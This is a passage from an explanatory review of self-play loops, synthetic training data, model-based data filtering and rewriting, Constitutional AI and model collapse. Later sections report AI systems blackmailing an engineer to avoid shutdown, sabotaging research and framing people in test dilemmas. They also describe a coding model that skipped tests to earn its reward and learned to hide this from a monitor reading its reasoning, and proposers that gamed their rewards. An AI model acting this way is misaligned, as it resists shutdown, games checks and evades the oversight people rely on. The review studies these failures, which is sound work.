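R-Zero and Explorer-Zero favour tasks that the solver gets right half the time, where a group of answers is least likely to be all correct or all incorrect. Absolute Zero favours harder tasks, which might suit a solver that is improving quickly. None of the studies compares these formulas directly. The exact formula may not matter much, since Absolute Zero performed almost as well without a trained proposer, and Wilf and colleagues' method performed almost as well without difficulty labels.

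### Runs that rise and then collapse

Marking a model's answers correctly doesn't guarantee that it will keep improving. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on competitive programming problems, using a program to mark its answers right or wrong. In one run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. People had supplied a fixed set of problems, so the fall can't have been caused by a model proposing bad ones.

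That curve comes from a single run, but Lin found the same pattern on a smaller scale in repeated experiments. Lin trained models in ten consecutive stages of 20 steps each. Within a stage, the success rate typically peaked and then fell by about 17 points. After ten stages, the success rate averaged 11.8% with an older training method and 20.7% with GRPO. Models trained with GRPO kept more of their gains from one stage to the next, but GRPO didn't prevent the drop within each stage.

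Lin thinks training first strengthens useful habits the model already has, then narrows its behaviour to a few brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. Penalties for moving too far from the original weights didn't stop the narrowing. With the older method, going back to the best checkpoint and shortening the next stage raised the final average to 22.2%. Combining this with GRPO gave mixed results, because one of three runs collapsed in its last stage.

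Systems that write their own questions decline too. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* studied R-Zero, a self-training loop whose accuracy peaked in the fourth of 15 rounds. Wang and colleagues found that its decline began in the ninth round and that the usual warning signs, such as the variety of the model's output, fluctuated without a clear pattern.

They proposed another measure. After each round, they train a small language model on all the questions and answers from that round. They then measure how much harder the next round's text is for this small model to predict:

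C = average prediction error on the new round − average prediction error on the previous round

If C is close to zero, the new round contains little that the previous one didn't. In the R-Zero run, C reached zero in the third round, one round before the peak and six before the decline. Wang and colleagues suggest stopping when C stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. This could prevent much wasted training, but C measures only whether the text is new, so a loop that kept producing new mistakes could score well.

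Yu and colleagues report a similar pattern for EasyRL, a method that trains a model on its own selected answers. A maths model with 7 billion weights improved from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and further rounds helped little or made it worse.

### Old problems in new words

Such declines occur partly because proposers start to repeat themselves. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording within a batch. Li and colleagues found that this penalty fell during training, which would suggest that the questions were becoming more varied, but two broader measures of repetition rose.

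The penalty misses two kinds of repetition. It doesn't compare new questions with those from earlier rounds, so the proposer can repeat them. It also compares words instead of methods. For example, one question might ask how many of 10 animals are rabbits and how many are hens if they have 28 legs in total, and another might ask how many of 10 vehicles are cars and how many are motorcycles if they have 28 wheels in total. The questions share few important words, but both reduce to x + y = 10 and 4x + 2y = 28, so a solver that can do one gains almost nothing from the other.

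Li and colleagues had another model turn each question into a short program with neutral variable names, then compared the programs with those from all earlier rounds. They also made old questions 30% of the solver's training data. With these changes, the model with 4 billion weights scored 50.7 on the maths tests after three rounds and 52.6 after five, whereas R-Zero typically stopped improving or got worse after three. The changes postponed the decline by at least two rounds, but Li and colleagues didn't report enough rounds to show that they had prevented it.

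SPADE draws on human writing for variety. In every round, the designer receives passages from a collection of 15,000 documents, such as web pages and science textbooks. Without them, it wrote the same game about a rotating maze 41 times in a row. A measure of how many distinct games a collection contains was 0.68 per game with the documents and 0.04 without. Removing the documents also lowered the best average test score from 58.3 to 53.5.

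A memory of earlier games that had challenged the player was about as important. Without it, the best score was 53.2. When Liu, Yu and colleagues removed the memory and also stopped training the designer, the score fell to 40.5, below the model's starting score of 50.2. A self-play loop can therefore make a model worse even when every game runs correctly and the documents keep the games varied.

### Proposers that exploit their reward

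A proposer can also learn to earn its reward without setting useful tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite work in which proposers were rewarded for variety to reduce repetition, but learned to game those rewards once training optimised for them. Supplying fresh human documents worked for longer.

SPADE's hints create a similar incentive. The designer gets the highest reward when the player fails without the hint and succeeds with it, which it can easily arrange by putting the solution in the hint. The instructions forbid giving the exact answer, but in one game the player always scored 0 without the hint and 1 with it, and Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the hint gave away nearly the whole method.

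They limit the problem by basing only 40% of the designer's final reward on the hint. The other 60% is highest for games that the player wins between 40% and 60% of the time without help, so a game that nobody can win without the hint earns little from this part.

Explorer-Zero rewards its proposer for each intermediate step it marks, which could encourage pointless steps. Liu, Belli and colleagues excluded duplicates and checked whether the proposer's actions contributed to the final task. A larger share did when the proposer was rewarded for steps, so it doesn't seem to have added many pointless ones.

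### How far the loops have run

Most of these loops have been short compared with AlphaGo Zero's, which improved over 40 days and 29 million games. R-Zero peaked after four rounds, and R-Diverse was still improving after five. Explorer-Zero trained for 200 steps, and the larger versions of Absolute Zero were still improving at their own kinds of task after 200. SPADE was strongest late in a 400-step run, but it received new passages of human writing throughout. No language model in these studies came close to AlphaGo Zero's long, steady improvement without human data.

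The studies also provide little evidence about whether such improvement has a limit in principle. Most of the models were small, and several research teams had modest budgets. Wilf and colleagues' main experiment took about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. In both Absolute Zero and SPADE, larger models gained more, so results from models with a few billion weights may understate how much the largest ones could gain.

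Recursive self-improvement usually also means that each improvement makes the next one easier. Chen, Wang and Qu call improvement bounded if a system gets better by a fixed external standard, and open-ended if the system changes the standard or the process by which it improves. They found that nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded improvement.

SPADE comes closest to the open-ended kind because it writes the scoring rules of its own games. But people chose the designer's reward and the tests of success. Liu, Yu and colleagues also list the fixed, human-written training algorithm as a limitation.

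AI systems also help develop AI. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an essay in which Anthropic reports that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted as of May 2026, while people still mostly decided which research problems to pursue. Such work could speed up AI development even if the gains from every self-play loop levelled off after a few rounds. Chen, Wang and Qu note that outsiders can observe this work only through what the companies choose to publish.

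## Models that select, rewrite and grade training data

OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on captions from a model built to describe images. Developers of language models now also use separate models to prepare training data. One selects web pages, another rewrites them, a third writes worked answers, and a fourth grades a chatbot's behavior. Most of these models don't improve along with the model they help train, so the process is closer to DALL-E 3's recaptioning than to AlphaGo's self-play.

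### Selecting web pages

Language models first train on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Most of the text comes from the web, which mixes useful articles with menus, advertisements and garbled pages. A large language model can tell the useful pages from the rest, but running it on every page would take too much computation. It needs about two arithmetic operations per weight to read one token, so a model with 72 billion weights would need about 1.4 × 10²³ operations to read a billion pages of 1,000 tokens each. The entire training of SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, took fewer operations, 1.1 × 10²³ according to *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026).

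The large model therefore scores only a sample, and a much smaller model learns to predict its scores. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes the training of an Arabic language model, is a typical example. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights rated 100,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A classifier then learned from these ratings, which is a form of distillation that transfers only one kind of judgement.

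The small classifier can be very simple. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Apple, examines a version in which an embedding model turns each page into a list of 384 numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The developers then keep only the highest-scoring fraction of the pages.

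Two datasets from 2024 made this approach standard. For FineWeb-Edu, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights supplied the ratings of educational value. According to Yang and colleagues, filtering by these ratings raised scores by 12% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and by 24% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Instead of ratings, DataComp-LM (DCLM) used a classifier trained to tell ordinary web pages from two collections of good text: beginners' explanations from Reddit, and instructions with answers, mostly written by models. A model with 7 billion weights trained on the filtered pages reached 64% on MMLU with 40% less computation than the previous best.

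The choice between the two designs seems to matter little. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports only modest differences between them when each selected pages in English and 20 other languages.

For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained two identical models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens each. One learned from pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated 4 or 5 for educational value, the other from pages it rated 0 or 1. The first averaged 11.8 on 12 tests and the second 8.8. The gap was wider on school science questions, where they scored 17.3 and 3.9. But the model trained on low-rated pages did better on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict how everyday situations are likely to continue, by 9.0 to 7.5. Filtering for educational value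 evidently removes some of the text from which models learn common sense.

The more practical comparison is with pages chosen at random. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models of several sizes trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens, and those given pages chosen by a model-based filter did significantly better on eight common tests than those given random pages. The new filter also beat FineWeb-Edu's method, but the two used ratings from different language models, so this result doesn't show which method is better.

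### What a quality filter selects

Developers often assume that a filter finds web pages resembling the good examples it learned from. Nait Saada and colleagues found that this is only half true. If p_H(x) is the probability of page x in the good collection and p_L(x) its probability on the ordinary web, an ideal classifier gives the page the score

s(x) = p_H(x) / (p_H(x) + p_L(x))

Suppose page A has a probability of 2 in a million in the good collection and 4 in a million on the web. Its score is 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33. Page B has probabilities of 1 and 0.1 in a million, so it scores 0.91. The classifier scores B much higher because B is so rare on the web, even though A is twice as likely in the good collection.

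The researchers trained models with 350 million weights on pages selected using several collections of good documents. Stricter filtering usually improved the models' answers to science questions but often made them worse at predicting the texts in the good collection, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. Training on the filtered pages could even work better than training on the good collection itself. That collection contains some poor documents, and the filter favours pages that resemble its better ones.

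Filtering data well therefore takes a particular skill, which a generally capable model may lack. *Data Filtering Networks*, a 2023 paper on filtering pictures and captions, had already found that a model that recognised images more accurately could select a worse training set than a less accurate model trained on cleaner data.

The best training text also depends on the model being trained. *BLADE* (2026) compares three ways of choosing text for a model with 7 billion weights. The model's average accuracy was 32.3 with random text, 37.2 with text chosen by a model with 1.1 billion weights, and 43.8 with text the larger model chose itself. The smaller model's choices probably helped less because it rejects text that is too hard for it but that the larger model could have learned from.

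Larger training runs also need less filtering. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), keeping only the best 3% of pages worked best for small amounts of computation, but lighter filtering worked better as the amount grew. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, when text is limited, not filtering at all can work best. Selection by a model mostly helps a student use limited computation well, and it helps less as computation grows.

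### Rewriting web pages

A model can rewrite a poor page instead of discarding it. This is the closest parallel to recaptioning and is done for a similar reason, since filtering also discards any useful information in a bad page. A captioning model works from the picture, which may show many things the original caption left out, but a rewriting model has only the page and what it learned in training, so it can't check a doubtful statement against another source.

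The rewriter's instructions strongly affect how well the student performs. Niklaus and colleagues had a model rewrite pages in many ways and trained a new student on each result, mixed half and half with original pages that the classifier had rated highly. The student trained on Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 13.1 and the one trained on condensed text averaged 13.2, slightly below the 13.8 of a student trained only on DCLM pages. Four more structured formats did better: tutorials (14.3), lists of questions and answers (14.5), tables with a question (14.8) and mathematical word problems with solutions (15.3). In one published example, the rewriter wrote a problem about a disc that turns 120 times a minute and calculated that it turns 600 times in five minutes.

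The student models were trained on formats that resemble the tests, which consist largely of questions. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish data that is better in general from data that only matches a test's format. In line with this distinction, the gains varied between tests. With their best rewriter, the table format raised the score on a reading test by 18.7 points over DCLM but lowered the HellaSwag score from 9.3 to 7.7.

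Rewriting can make pages that a filter would reject useful for training. A student model trained only on highly rated pages averaged 11.8, and replacing half of them with rewritten versions of the worst pages raised the average to 13.0. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports a similar result in German. A model trained entirely on rewritten versions of pages with low educational value did about as well as models trained on original pages of higher quality.

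### How much text to rewrite

OpenAI used 95% synthetic captions for DALL-E 3, the highest share it tested. The best synthetic shares for text are mostly lower and depend on what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | Measure | Best share of rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Prediction of varied human text | About 30% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Prediction of varied human text | 32% in the largest run |
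| Roberts and colleagues | Answers to questions | Rising towards 77% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 12 tests, mostly questions | 60–80% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Maths and code | 100% |

The first row comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), who trained more than 1,000 models at Meta. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds original text needed only one tenth to one fifth as much training to predict as accurately as models trained on original text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on the originals. The 30% figure is approximate because the experiment that searched for the best share tested nothing between 20% and 50%, though other runs used 33%.

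Niklaus and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points. The average rose from 15.1 at 10% to 16.8 at 60% and then hardly changed. Differences of 0.1 between the higher shares are smaller than those from changing the random starting numbers, so the experiment does not identify a single best share.

Roberts and colleagues used the same rewriter and the same four formats, which makes the disagreement between 32% and 60–80% easier to explain. The best share they found varied widely with the test. A model needs plenty of human writing in its training data to predict human writing, but it can learn more about answering questions from text already arranged as questions.

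They also counted the cost of rewriting, which the other two studies left out when comparing shares. They predict a model's loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

N is the number of weights in the student, D the number of training tokens, R the rewritten share and T the amount of human text available. The first two terms shrink as the student and its training data grow. E(R) is the loss that would remain even for an enormous model, and it depends on the share. F is a penalty for training on the same human text repeatedly. The researchers estimated the remaining constants from small training runs and then looked for the share that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation:

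C = 6ND + 4N_r·D·R

Here N_r is the number of weights in the rewriter. Training takes six operations per weight per token, while rewriting takes two operations per weight to read each token and two to write its replacement.

The best share of rewritten data grows with the student because rewriting takes less compute relative to training a larger model. With a rewriter of 1.7 billion weights, rewriting 32% of the data adds less than 2% to the compute needed to train a student with 22 billion weights. For a student with 200 million weights, rewriting the same share would take 1.8 times as much compute as the training. The formula put the best share for predicting human text below 10% for the smallest runs and at 32% for a run of 10²² operations. Roberts and colleagues then trained four models at that scale, with shares of 0%, 32%, 50% and 100%. The 32% model did best, and its loss was within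 1.1% of the prediction.

Synthetic text can probably make up a higher share of an image generator's captions than of a language model's training data. An image generator only needs captions that fit the pictures, and alt text often fits badly. It doesn't have to reproduce web captions, whereas a language model learns to write text like the original web pages.

### How large the rewriter must be

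A small rewriter can work as well as a much larger one. When Niklaus and colleagues used Gemma 3 models to write word problems, the students' average score rose from 13.8 with a rewriter of 270 million weights to 15.3 with one of a billion. Rewriters with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights gave averages between 14.7 and 15.1. The pattern was similar for larger students. A student with 6.2 billion weights gained 2.5 points when the rewriter grew from 270 million to a billion weights, and only 0.2 more when it grew to 12 billion.

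Kang and colleagues put the minimum useful size for a rewriter higher. In their experiments, a Llama 3 rewriter with 8 billion weights was consistently better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better and sometimes worse. They asked for plainer rewriting, started from unfiltered pages and measured how well models predicted human text, any of which could explain the difference between the two studies. In both, the gains from a larger rewriter stop well below the size of the largest models. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from a company that prepares training data, likewise reports that a rewriter's quality doesn't predict the quality of its data.

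The choice of captioner, by contrast, made a substantial difference. A weak captioner will misidentify what is in the picture, whereas a rewriter is given the facts in words and mainly has to rearrange them.

SmolLM2 was the best of six small models tested as rewriters, with an average score of 16.6, while a Qwen 3 model of the same size scored 14.5. In a sample of word problems, all of Qwen's outputs followed the instructions, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's. But Qwen's outputs were also far more alike, and about three quarters of them began with the same word. Niklaus and colleagues think this lack of variety outweighed the better formatting. Judging the two models only by whether each output was complete would have favored Qwen, the worse rewriter.

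### Catching up with a teacher and overtaking it

A teacher can also write the answers from scratch. In the most common form of distillation for language models, a strong model solves a problem step by step, and the student trains to predict every token of the solution. Tesauro called this kind of feedback a teacher signal. A correct solution of 500 tokens gives the student a small correction at each token, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable answers gives it only a single number as the reward for its own attempt.

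That makes distillation very efficient. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

Such a jump shows how quickly an ability can spread from one model to another, but it doesn't show that models can exceed the best available teacher. The student trains to reproduce the teacher's solutions, including the mistakes. As the student comes to resemble the teacher, it has less left to learn from it. AlphaGo Zero's search, by contrast, improved along with the network that imitated it.

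Rewriting often includes some distillation, since the rewriter can add things it knows to the page. Roberts and colleagues found a clear case when they used SmolLM2 as the rewriter. It had trained on specialised collections of mathematics and code, while their source pages contained little of either. Training on only the rewritten pages instead of only the originals cut the error in predicting code from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte, the average amount of information needed to correct the model's predictions for each byte, or roughly each character. On a test covering many programming languages, a student model trained on 32% rewritten text scored 0.69, far better than the 1.11 of a student trained without any. This closed much of the gap to the rewriter, which still did better at 0.51.

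On ordinary text, the same student did overtake SmolLM2, predicting 10 of 16 collections better with about a tenth of the computation. This is limited evidence that a student can outgrow the model that prepares its data, because the student trained without rewritten text had already beaten SmolLM2 on six of the 16. The rewritten pages helped with the other four. The student was also about 13 times as large as its rewriter and learned mainly from human writing, both of which could have helped it get ahead.

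A second experiment, by Roberts and colleagues, comes closer to self-improvement. They trained a model on only 5 billion tokens of human text for one pass, then had it rewrite that text. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewritten versions. A model with 3 billion weights trained only on the originals began to get worse after about three passes. At all four sizes tested, mixing in rewritten text gave a better result than the best run on the originals alone. The best share of rewritten text in the mixture grew from 13% to 71% as the researchers allowed more training.

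The rewriter learned the format from 1,000 pages rewritten by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. These were too few to pass on much knowledge, so most of the gain must have come from having the same information in several forms. A student model can learn from varied forms for longer than it can from exact repetition. This agrees with the theory of usable information, since rewriting adds computation but hardly any new facts.

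### Grading behaviour against written principles

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, not to behave well as an assistant. Developers usually add a stage in which people compare pairs of answers, and a preference model learns to give each answer a score r. The scores should match the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Apart from the scale, this is how Elo ratings work. If A scores 2 points more than B, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The chatbot then trains by reinforcement learning to write answers with high scores.

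Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in December 2022, replaced most human judgements about harmful answers with judgements by a model. In the first of its two stages, the model critiques and revises its own answers. Suppose it has told a user how to read an ex-partner's private messages. The model then receives that answer along with a written principle, such as that answers should not help anyone break the law. It writes a critique, noting that the answer would help someone spy on another person, and revises the answer. The developers then fine-tune the model on many such revisions.

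In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a model picks the one that better follows one of the principles. A preference model is trained on these choices and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. People still wrote the principles, and in the original version they also compared how helpful the answers were.

The first stage resembles recaptioning, except that the principles guide the model's output instead of OpenAI's choice of what a caption should mention. The second stage has no equivalent in DALL-E 3's training. A model judges the answers, much as the rules of Go decided who won AlphaGo's games, but unlike the rules, it can be wrong.

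### Teaching Claude Why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how well several kinds of model-written data improve behaviour. They did this because Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair, which it can use to blackmail him. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools that an agent uses.

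The main measure was the average rate of misconduct across three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%.

| Further training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
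| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

For the second row, Claude wrote responses to about 10,000 invented dilemmas, and a model removed those that showed misconduct. Every remaining example showed the right action, but training on them had little effect. Filtering with Anthropic's preference model worked even less well, probably because it was poor at judging behaviour in such situations. For the third row, the researchers gave Claude instructions about ethical values while it wrote the responses, then deleted the instructions before training. The chosen actions were still acceptable, but the responses now explained the reasons for them.

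The advice data is the most interesting because it looks least like the test. In it, a user, not the AI, faces a dilemma and asks what to do. Claude wrote the requests and drafted the answers. It then reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely. Misconduct was about 1% with every step included, 2% without the revision of the users' requests, and 19% without the final rewrite of the answers. The final rewrite, the step that mattered most, closely resembles the critique and revision in Constitutional AI.

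Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on model-written documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. They suspected that in unfamiliar situations Claude falls back on what it learned from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories didn't involve blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

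These results cover a few staged situations and mostly older, smaller models. Comparing the kinds of data offers a more general lesson. Training directly on similar dilemmas brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had engaged in unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' warning that their tests couldn't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. They found some data whose effects carried over to new situations, but they admit they don't fully understand why, so developers can't yet rely on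 the next dataset to do the same.

Models can also take over the search for better data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods as well as data to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten and worked on a separate test and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could use existing public tests of these problems to see whether a change had worked.

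### When the student can fool the grader

Training a model to score well with a grader makes high-scoring answers more likely at every step, including those that score well only because of a flaw in the grader. A similar error in a quality filter would spoil a few pages of the dataset, because web pages don't change in response to the filter, but in training against a grader it can come to dominate the trained model's behaviour.

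*RePro* (2025) describes a rewriter trained by reinforcement learning, with one reward for the quality of the new text and another for its faithfulness to the original. The developers could easily foresee that a rewriter rewarded only for faithfulness would learn to copy the page, so they didn't test that reward alone. Using both rewards prevents copying, but the developers had to anticipate the problem to choose this design.

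Researchers at OpenAI studied a harder case in March 2025. They were training a reasoning model to write programs, and tests checked whether each program worked. The model found ways to end the tests early or skip them, which earned it the reward without solving the problem. It often wrote this plan in its reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

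The researchers tried lowering the reward whenever GPT-4o found signs of cheating in the model's reasoning. A little of this training helped, but more of it taught the model to cheat without mentioning it, and GPT-4o could no longer detect most of the cheating. The researchers concluded that developers should avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning, even if this leaves some bad behaviour visible.

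Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful even without such pressure. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity. These monitors don't depend on what the model writes, but if developers used the monitors' outputs as a reward, the model might learn to evade them too.

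## What students inherit from their teachers

DALL-E 3 inherited its captioner's invented plant names, a fault that anyone could have found by comparing the captions with the pictures. Other inherited faults are much harder to see. If a teacher model's output rarely covers a subject, its student may never learn about that subject, even though no training example looks wrong. A student can also pick up its teacher's preference for cats from text that never mentions cats.

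### How rare items disappear

Suppose a collection of 100 bird captions describes 60 sparrows, 39 robins and one hoopoe. A model learns these shares perfectly and writes 100 new captions, which become the entire training set for the next model. On average, one of them will mention a hoopoe, but the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the next model gives hoopoes a probability of zero, and no later model will mention them. Even if two or three of the new captions mention hoopoes, the bird can still disappear in a later round.

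| Captions among the original 100 | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 5 rounds | Gone after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 20% | 41% |

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this kind of decline model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare items. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and varies much less. They show that if every round uses only the previous round's output and the sample size stays fixed, only one item eventually remains. In the example, there is a 60% chance that this item is the sparrow and a 1% chance that it is the hoopoe.

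That end may be a long way off. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the time it takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text. A word that occurred 1,000 times should therefore last about 100 times as long as one that occurred ten times. Models lose rare knowledge early and keep common knowledge for many rounds of training.

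### Replacing old data or adding to it

To test this on a language model, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a 64-token continuation for each 64-token block of the articles. The next model trained on these continuations, and so on. The researchers measured perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

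When no original text was kept, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly, though these models also trained for twice as many passes. In one example, the first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with more about churches, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The method used to generate text probably sped up the decline, because it searched for highly probable continuations and so tended to leave out rare wording.

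In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that most such experiments discard the old data, whereas new web pages usually join the old ones. They trained series of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, error on the original stories rose over successive models. When the new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed level or fell. Error still rose, though more slowly, with a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate, so the larger dataset did not fully explain the difference.

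GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from models. The experiment shows that keeping a fixed original collection helps, but not that the collection has to be human-written.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round's data replace the last, the expected error after n rounds is

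E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) · n

If the data accumulate, it is

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of input variables and T is the number of examples added per round. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When data from round i are added, they make up 1/i of the training set, so their noise moves the model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. For a purely synthetic dataset that grows each round, the terms are 1/i instead, and their sum keeps rising slowly.

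| Rounds | Replace the data | Larger synthetic dataset each round | Add to the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's. Adding synthetic data keeps the damage small, but the first model, trained only on real data, is still the best in this setting. The results for pictures were less reassuring than those for stories. When the researchers trained image models on photographs of faces and added each round's output to the training data, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses largely disappeared.

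*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) nevertheless warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which a tiny share of synthetic data stopped larger training sets from improving a model. In their proof, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit as collapse. Both findings can be true. If 1% of captions always call a hoopoe a woodpecker, collecting more captions with the same 1% won't correct the mistake, but the mistake won't grow either.

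The findings of Shumailov and colleagues therefore hold for a loop that discards its original data and gets nothing new from outside, while those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues hold when the original data stay and each model trains on the whole growing collection. Real developers fall somewhere in between, and the proof doesn't cover their case. They can keep old human text but can't afford to train on everything, so each model may train on less human writing as synthetic pages multiply. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability also depends on how good the first model was.

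### Whether verification prevents collapse

A verifier can remove bad examples before the next model trains on them, but it can't add hoopoes back to the data once they no longer appear in the generator's captions. A verifier trained only on sparrows and robins may even reject a correct hoopoe caption as a mistake.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examines this second problem. A perfect verifier could stabilise the loop, but the organisations with the most reason to use synthetic data have little data of their own to judge it by. Selecting samples based on such narrow data removes variety that later rounds need.

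*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses linear regression and finds that verified synthetic data can improve a model in the short term. Whether it does depends on the amount of data, the verifier's bias and how strict the filtering is. Stricter filtering removes more random noise but also pulls the model further towards the verifier's errors.

The amount of data per round also matters in practice. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports experiments on mathematical reasoning in which a reward model filtered the generated solutions. With the same amount of data in every round, performance rose and then fell, much like the self-play loops that stalled after a few rounds. Performance was smoother and generally rose when the amount increased each round, though some runs still declined after very extensive training. Verification thus seems more reliable at delaying collapse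 than at preventing it, unless the verifier is very accurate and the generator keeps producing rare cases.

### Training on generated pictures

DALL-E 3 learned from synthetic captions of collected pictures. Aubin and colleagues tested what happens when the pictures are synthetic too. They trained six image models on different mixtures of ImageNet photographs and images from FLUX.2-klein-4B, an open image generator, then compared the models' images with real photographs using FID, where lower is better. A higher diversity score means ten images from the same prompt differ more from one another.

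| Synthetic images | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 7.2 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 0.47 |

FID was slightly worse with 10% synthetic images than with photographs alone, but better with 50% or 75%. The model's images also matched their prompts better when the training data included some synthetic images. Both measures got much worse only when no photographs were left. This is encouraging for anyone who can keep a quarter of the data real, but the test covers only one step from teacher to student, so it doesn't show what would happen if the new model's images were used to train another.

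An image generator can improve without becoming a better source of training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) used 13 open models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate training pictures for 200 kinds of object, then trained an image classifier on each model's pictures and tested it on real photographs. Newer generators tended to produce worse classifiers, as did generators with higher scores on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for.

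The researchers found that the newer models' pictures were attractive but too alike, and that their fine textures differed from those in photographs. The decline was clearest when the prompt was only the name of an object. Detailed captions helped but didn't restore the missing variety. Part of the problem may be that newer generators usually train on long captions and so work poorly with one-word prompts, but the researchers didn't test this.

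### Subliminal learning

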